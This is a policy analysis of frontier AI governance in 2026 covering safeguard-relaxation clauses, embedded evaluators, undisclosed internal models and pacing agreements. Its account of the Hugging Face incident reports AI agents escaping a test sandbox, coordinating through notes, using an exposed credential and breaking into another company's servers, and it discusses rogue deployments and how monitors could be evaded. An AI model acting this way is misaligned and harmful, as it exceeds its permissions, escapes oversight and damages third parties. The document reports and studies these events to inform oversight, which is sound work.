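OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not let the company relax its safeguards in response to rivals. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has added enough protection. However, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change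 and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said more vaguely that the company might not adopt all its own measures unless other developers adopted similar ones.

A clause like OpenAI's could lower standards. As a simplified example, suppose companies A and C have both promised to release a model with a certain hacking ability only if its safeguards stop 99 percent of malicious requests.

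1. Company B, which has promised nothing, releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop 90 percent.
2. A tests B's model and reasons that attackers will simply use that one, so A's stricter safeguards now prevent little harm.
3. A releases its own model with safeguards that stop 95 percent. It is still stricter than B, but 50 of every 1,000 malicious requests now succeed instead of 10.
4. B improves its safeguards to 99 percent. A is now the least protective, and C can cite A's release to justify 96 percent.

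Each decision is defensible when the company makes it. But A's standard stays at 95 percent after B has fixed the original problem, unless A's framework requires A to raise it back to 99 percent.

A's decision also depends on correctly judging whether B's model is comparable. Public rankings sometimes disagree, so a company that wanted to invoke its clause could pick the ranking that suited it.

The case for such clauses is strongest when the danger is misuse by customers, because an attacker needs only one unsafe model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's recklessness does not make another company's model safer. If two companies each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

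The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

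Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than its policy requires. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale for reasons unrelated to the policy. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a model close to Anthropic's best. But a company can reverse a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so competitors have little reason to rely on it.

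### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators usually get little time, information or access, which makes their work less rigorous. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer and can follow a model through training, talk to the people building it and check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

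METR tried a limited form of this early in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment. Pressure for permanent access grew in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September, Amodei promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, then committed to similar oversight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

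As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, according to sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers had by then signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings.

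On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text.

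METR's staff can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they usually can't see model architecture (the design of the neural network). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architecture details when there is a strong reason. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

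Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access:

- First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
- Third-tier evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

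Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR's six staff may spend much of their time reading documents, but they can choose what to read and ask employees what they have missed, which earlier outside testers mostly couldn't do.

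### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Its findings, without a company veto but with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions of confidential information |
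| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | General findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team at OpenAI, with six people for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a six-week placement starting in early December. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

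The rules on redaction have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

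OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a company misjudged a risk, because publishing that finding doesn't help an attacker. Anthropic is not publicly known to have a similar right to delay METR's reports.

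The tightest restriction is on unreleased models. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it found that an internal model was far ahead of anything on the market, it could not tell the public.

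OpenAI also pre-approves the employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo about something substantive, Apollo must involve OpenAI. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

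Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

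The critics are right that this is not what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects as useful research by credible organisations, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI fired three safety researchers before the announcement, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three see the new terms as a retreat. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

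### Who controls the evaluators

Formal rights to publish may not be enough if evaluators depend on a company's goodwill for their next visit. For example, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

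The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Longer access and larger teams would help.

Payment creates a different conflict of interest, because an evaluator may depend on income from the company it evaluates. Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic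 is funding its own independent evaluator*. An industry fund could pay evaluators without letting any one company cut off their income, but somebody would still have to choose the evaluators.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September leaves that choice open. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it, as did Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should set up four layers of control:

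1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

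Unlike most of the disclosure rules, the accord covers training as well as release. But it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, will exclude auditors with a financial interest in the company. The accord's auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public.

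Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Senator Mark Warner responded that the president was not taking the risks seriously. The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. The first deadline is tight for a company without an evaluator. It falls 28 days after the meeting, and OpenAI took 65 days to go from Altman's promise to its four agreements.

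The two signatories with embedded evaluators interpret the third layer differently. OpenAI presents its four limited projects as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Amodei wants Congress to go further, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. A law could stop a company from ending an evaluator's access after an unfavorable report, which neither the accord nor the current agreements can do.

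## Models that are used inside companies but not released

Outsiders who track releases see a model only when its developer decides to show it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and researchers' tests, but have no such sources for a model that only its developer uses. The paper describes the problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee such a model and only oversight could force the company to provide it. Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions than public ones. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, and a company can let a model change the company's code or start training runs.

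Outsiders cannot see the delay between a model's first internal use and its release, or the capability gap between the best model inside any company and the best one on the market. The two can vary independently. A company can use a mediocre model internally for a year without adding to the capability gap, and a sudden advance can open a large gap in a day.

### How long companies wait

Developers rarely say when their staff began using a model, so outsiders can put dates on only a handful of cases.

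| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | What the public got | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training, about August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) | An early form, known as Q*, existed by November 2023 | First version, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Announcement and limited access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
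| A sibling of GPT-6 Astra | Running in a test on 19 July 2026 | Astra's system card, 3 September 2026 | 46 days |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Running in a test on 26 June 2026 | Disclosure after an incident, 21 July 2026 | No release |

The first two cases come from Buck and Anders's essay on Redwood Research's blog, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Both figures probably overstate the delay, because GPT-4 was not ready for use when pre-training ended and Q* may have been much weaker than o1. The Astra figure is only a rough guide because the model running on 19 July came from the same family but had different post-training.

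Buck and Anders think competition has shortened these delays, and that OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. Their best guess is that an AI company's private information is now about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They expect delays to grow again if one company pulls well ahead, since it would then feel less pressure to release its models. A deliberate pause can also lengthen the delay. Anthropic began a pause on general releases on 30 November, and its delay will grow if its staff keep using new models during the pause.

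Safety work such as a pause in training also delays releases, so a long delay doesn't prove that a company is hiding something. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### How much progress a delay hides

On Epoch AI's index, the best public score has been rising by 14 points a year. If progress inside the companies follows the same trend, the hidden part is easy to estimate:

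hidden points = 14 × (months of delay ÷ 12)

Therefore, if a company releases its models four months after it starts using them, its public score is 4.7 points below that of its best internal model. This gap is roughly equal to the lead that put Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in November, so the company could appear to be second while using the best model in the world. The 42 days before the Mythos Preview announcement account for only 1.6 points, less than the index's usual margin of error.

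This calculation fails when progress jumps. When OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024, the better of the two scored 136.6, up from 130.0 for the previous best public model. Non-reasoning models were improving by 6 points a year, so the jump equaled more than a year of ordinary progress. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that improvement the company had already achieved by November 2023.

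OpenAI's own version of the index shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The choice of period, rather than faster progress inside the company, could explain this higher rate. Epoch AI's public record rose by 11.7 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 16.5 a year.

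A single score can also fail to show what makes an internal model dangerous. OpenAI's internal research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but OpenAI had trained the internal model to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. The internal model did most of the damage in the best-documented case of an unreleased model harming outsiders.

### The Hugging Face incident

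In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Their safeguards were switched off for the test, and they guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's technical report traces the escape to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that agents could use even when they had no internet access. The trouble started two months before the break-in:

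| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in Artifactory; one uses an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
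| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decide that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload Artifactory; OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control, adds restrictions and resumes hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
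| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised server to administrator access in several clusters of machines.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The public learned of the internal model 56 days after the agents first got online, and only because the agents had attacked another company. Release monitoring could not have revealed the model, since OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI stopped running the model on 25 July, so outsiders are unlikely ever to test it.

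OpenAI concedes that it could have reacted sooner, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of Hugging Face*. An internal team saw the unauthorised internet access in May, but even in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its importance. This is a problem for any reporting rule, because a company can't report what its managers haven't noticed.

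OpenAI's account was also incomplete. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

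### Mathematical and cryptographic results

Companies sometimes reveal what an unreleased model can do by publishing its work. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. A computer has checked the main result, so outsiders can be sure that the model has this ability without using it. A proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or how long the company had been using the model.

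Companies have reasons to publish less in cryptography. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the current US standards.

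Five days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported something more serious. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. That is a sensible way to handle a security flaw, but it leaves the public with little idea of how capable the models are. The best public clue is that both companies moved their own switch to newer encryption standards up to the first half of 2027.

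### How much AI research AI now does

Internal models matter more as companies use them to build the next ones. If one company's internal research progressed at twice the public trend, a four-month release delay would leave 9.3 index points of progress out of public view instead of 4.7. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show whether this is happening, so the evidence has to come from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures, but the figures measure different things.

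Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. AI leads at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5.

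Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for this kind of measurement and that AI systems helped to judge the AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

The 26 percent also does not measure how much faster research has become. If the percentages reflect working time, the work Claude leads takes no human time, and everything else stays the same, researchers would finish the same work in 74 percent of the time, making them about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. Anthropic's August Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

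OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish the tasks that researchers give them, grouped by OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

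OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing this kind of code, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring rose to three quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66 percent even if the agents had not improved. Using a fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but the results would be less representative of the work researchers need done.

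People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. Their answers suggest that access to the latest internal model is an advantage, though they were judging their own company's product.

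### Proposals for reporting internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the subject from Apollo Research, warned that economic and strategic incentives could lead companies to keep more systems entirely for themselves. California has since required large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but its law sets no minimum content. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively", the word that determines when a company must review a model's risks before using it internally. It also doesn't specify which changes to a model require a new summary. Developers can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without giving it a new version number, so a summary may soon be out of date.

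Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what such reports should contain. Companies would publish a summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive details. The paper gives priority to four questions:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to them?
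- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- What share of changes to the systems that train its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The first question directly addresses the capability gap. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has been running, but gave these questions lower priority. That is the wrong choice for monitoring, because outsiders need the start date to measure the delay, and a company can report it in one line.

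Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The second condition matters more because a fixed 90-day schedule with a random starting point would have had only a 47 percent chance of producing a report in the 42 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. "Significant change" still needs a definition. A rule could say that the first use of any model that beats the company's best public one counts as a significant change.

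The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. If a company disclosed how it divides its computing power, rivals might learn of a new training run long before release. They might also speed up their own work if they saw it moving resources into automated research. Charnock and colleagues propose giving such figures to regulators in confidence, or publishing them later or in a less precise form. This is a good answer for most of the information, and a start date reveals very little once the model is public.

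Confidential reports can still leak, and details of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues recommend the secure document systems that auditors already use, which protect files but can't stop a recipient from talking. The risk of leaks is a reason to keep technical details of safeguards out of routine reports, but a poor reason to withhold a model's existence from regulators, since the public first heard of Mythos through Anthropic's own mistake.

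The reporting burden should be modest for companies that already write system cards and quarterly summaries for California. Most of the cost would come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate this cost. Some benchmarks are expensive to run reliably, but developers already run many of them before a release.

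A more worrying possibility is that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to report what they found. Keeping unflattering findings confidential would reduce that temptation, but it would also reduce public pressure to fix the problems. OpenAI, however, wants the law to require AI labs to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

Reports also need checking, since a company could understate what its internal models can do. One way is to assess the models over a fixed period, whether or not a release is coming, as METR did at four companies in February and March 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. OpenAI's agents first tried to get past Artifactory less than two months after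 the assessment period ended.

The companies could not veto METR's public report, but they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling readers. METR admits that it made some decisions, including which redactions to contest, partly because it needed good relations with the companies. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. A law requiring participation would prevent companies from withdrawing quietly, which they are most likely to do when the findings are bad.

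## Which pacing agreements could be checked by watching releases

In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that frontier development should slow down. A pacing agreement among companies or states needs a way to detect violations, and release data is the easiest evidence to collect. Its usefulness depends on what the agreement limits. Anyone can see whether a company has kept a promise to wait six months between releases, but a few months without a release are only weak evidence that it has stopped improving its models.

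### What the statements of 2026 ask for

In a 4 June essay on AI systems that help build their successors, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but it did not call for a pause. It expected to slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. OpenAI argued the same week that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

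The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't promise to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause now but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

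Five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 3 September 2026). The labs would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators did not specify what the framework should limit. They did not see it as a replacement for laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

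The most detailed plan came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing, Anthropic's chief executive means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
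3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the plan, but that Musk said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would be the easiest to check from outside, but it would do the least to slow AI development.

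In his 30 November sequel, Amodei added a "speed limit" to his principles for federal law. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. He also wants the law to block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

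### Six things a rule could limit

The table covers the case where a company is willing to cheat and outsiders have only public release data and their own tests of released models.

| What the rule limits | Could release data show a breach? | How late | What a cheater could do unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing between releases | Yes | The same day | Keep training and using better models internally; present a new model as an update |
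| Capability at release | Usually, if the breach is large | Days for an index score; months if the ability appears only with better tools | Hide abilities behind classifiers; keep anything above the cap in-house |
| Tests passed before release | A missing test, if results must be public; a weak test, rarely | Release day for a missing test; months or never for a weak one | Test an earlier snapshot, choose easy tasks, make little effort at elicitation |
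| Training compute | Sometimes for open-weight models, rarely for closed ones | Weeks or months after release; never without a release | Train a large model secretly and release a smaller one distilled from it |
| Internal deployment | No | Only when a leak, an incident or the company itself reveals the date | Use the model for months and report a later start |
| Research itself | No, except as an unexplained jump in a later model | Months or years | Run experiments, improve algorithms, automate the work |

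**Spacing.** If each company had to wait six months between general releases of frontier models, anyone could spot a violation the same day from the release dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days after Fable 5, which would have been a month early even if the rule ignored the update in between. But the rule might not slow research. If companies kept improving their models at the recent public rate of 14 index points a year and held the improvements back until the next permitted release, each release would be seven points better than the last. These larger, less frequent jumps would give defenders less chance to adapt.

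The rule would also need to define a new model, because a company could call almost anything an update. It could count a version as new if it raises the company's score on Epoch AI's index by more than three points, which is about the index's margin of error.

**Capability at release.** That margin equals nearly three months of progress at the usual rate, so a company that exceeded a cap by that much could plausibly deny it. Classifiers can also hide a model's hacking ability from outside testers, as they did with Fable 5. A breach can appear late even if nobody cheated, because a better harness can push a model that was within the limit in September over it in November without any change to the weights.

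Amodei's definition of pacing mostly amounts to a rule that models must be tested before release. Outsiders could compare the release date with the date of a published test report, and a release without a report would be an obvious breach. It would be much harder for them to judge whether the test was any good. Apollo Research's three-day test of Astra would have satisfied a simple rule, although Apollo drew no firm conclusion from it.

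**Training compute.** Outside estimates of the compute used to train closed models are so rough that they would expose only a very large breach of a limit, and only after someone had worked out which data centre trained the model. Distillation would also let a company release a strong model without exceeding the limit.

**Internal deployment.** Suppose a 90-day wait before research use had applied to Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders know when Anthropic's staff began using the model only because the company published the date six weeks later. A company breaking the rule could have published a later date or none.

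An agreement to slow research would be hard to check by watching releases, which show only the products of that research. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting when those products suddenly start improving faster is slow and prone to false alarms. A company that had promised to slow its research could also attribute a good new model to work it did before the agreement.

Release data can therefore show whether companies follow rules about what they offer customers. The rules that would slow progress apply before release, and checking compliance with them requires evaluators inside the companies or some control over chips.

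### Capping capability itself

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. Developers would agree not to cross a common capability limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026)). One possible milestone is an alternative to today's systems that check a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The limit would apply to models in development, whether or not anyone released them.

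Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. Better predictions mean a lower loss. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent on average (a geometric mean), and a model at 0.69 would give it 50 percent.

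Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks because a developer can follow it during training and nobody has to write harder questions every few months. But Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will mean larger gains in intelligence. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity.

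Because of the last weakness, perplexity could not serve as the only limit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In Epoch AI's September data, those models score 126 and 153.3, a gain of 27 points. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that gain.

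In a joint statement on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, generalised the idea, saying that society should limit how much smarter than people AI can become and raise the limit as safety improves. Diario TI noted that they did not specify the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's measurements come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. However, he wants the law to set the limits, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among labs.

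The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, would go much further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

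The draft's training limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and by Epoch AI's estimates DeepSeek-V3.2 took at least four times as much compute as the draft allows. Release data would help a little in enforcing this limit. If someone published the weights of a new model that size, anyone could count its parameters and see that the training run was probably illegal. A serious cheater would keep the weights private, so MIRI relies on tracking chips and checking what they are used for.

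### How often the frontier moves

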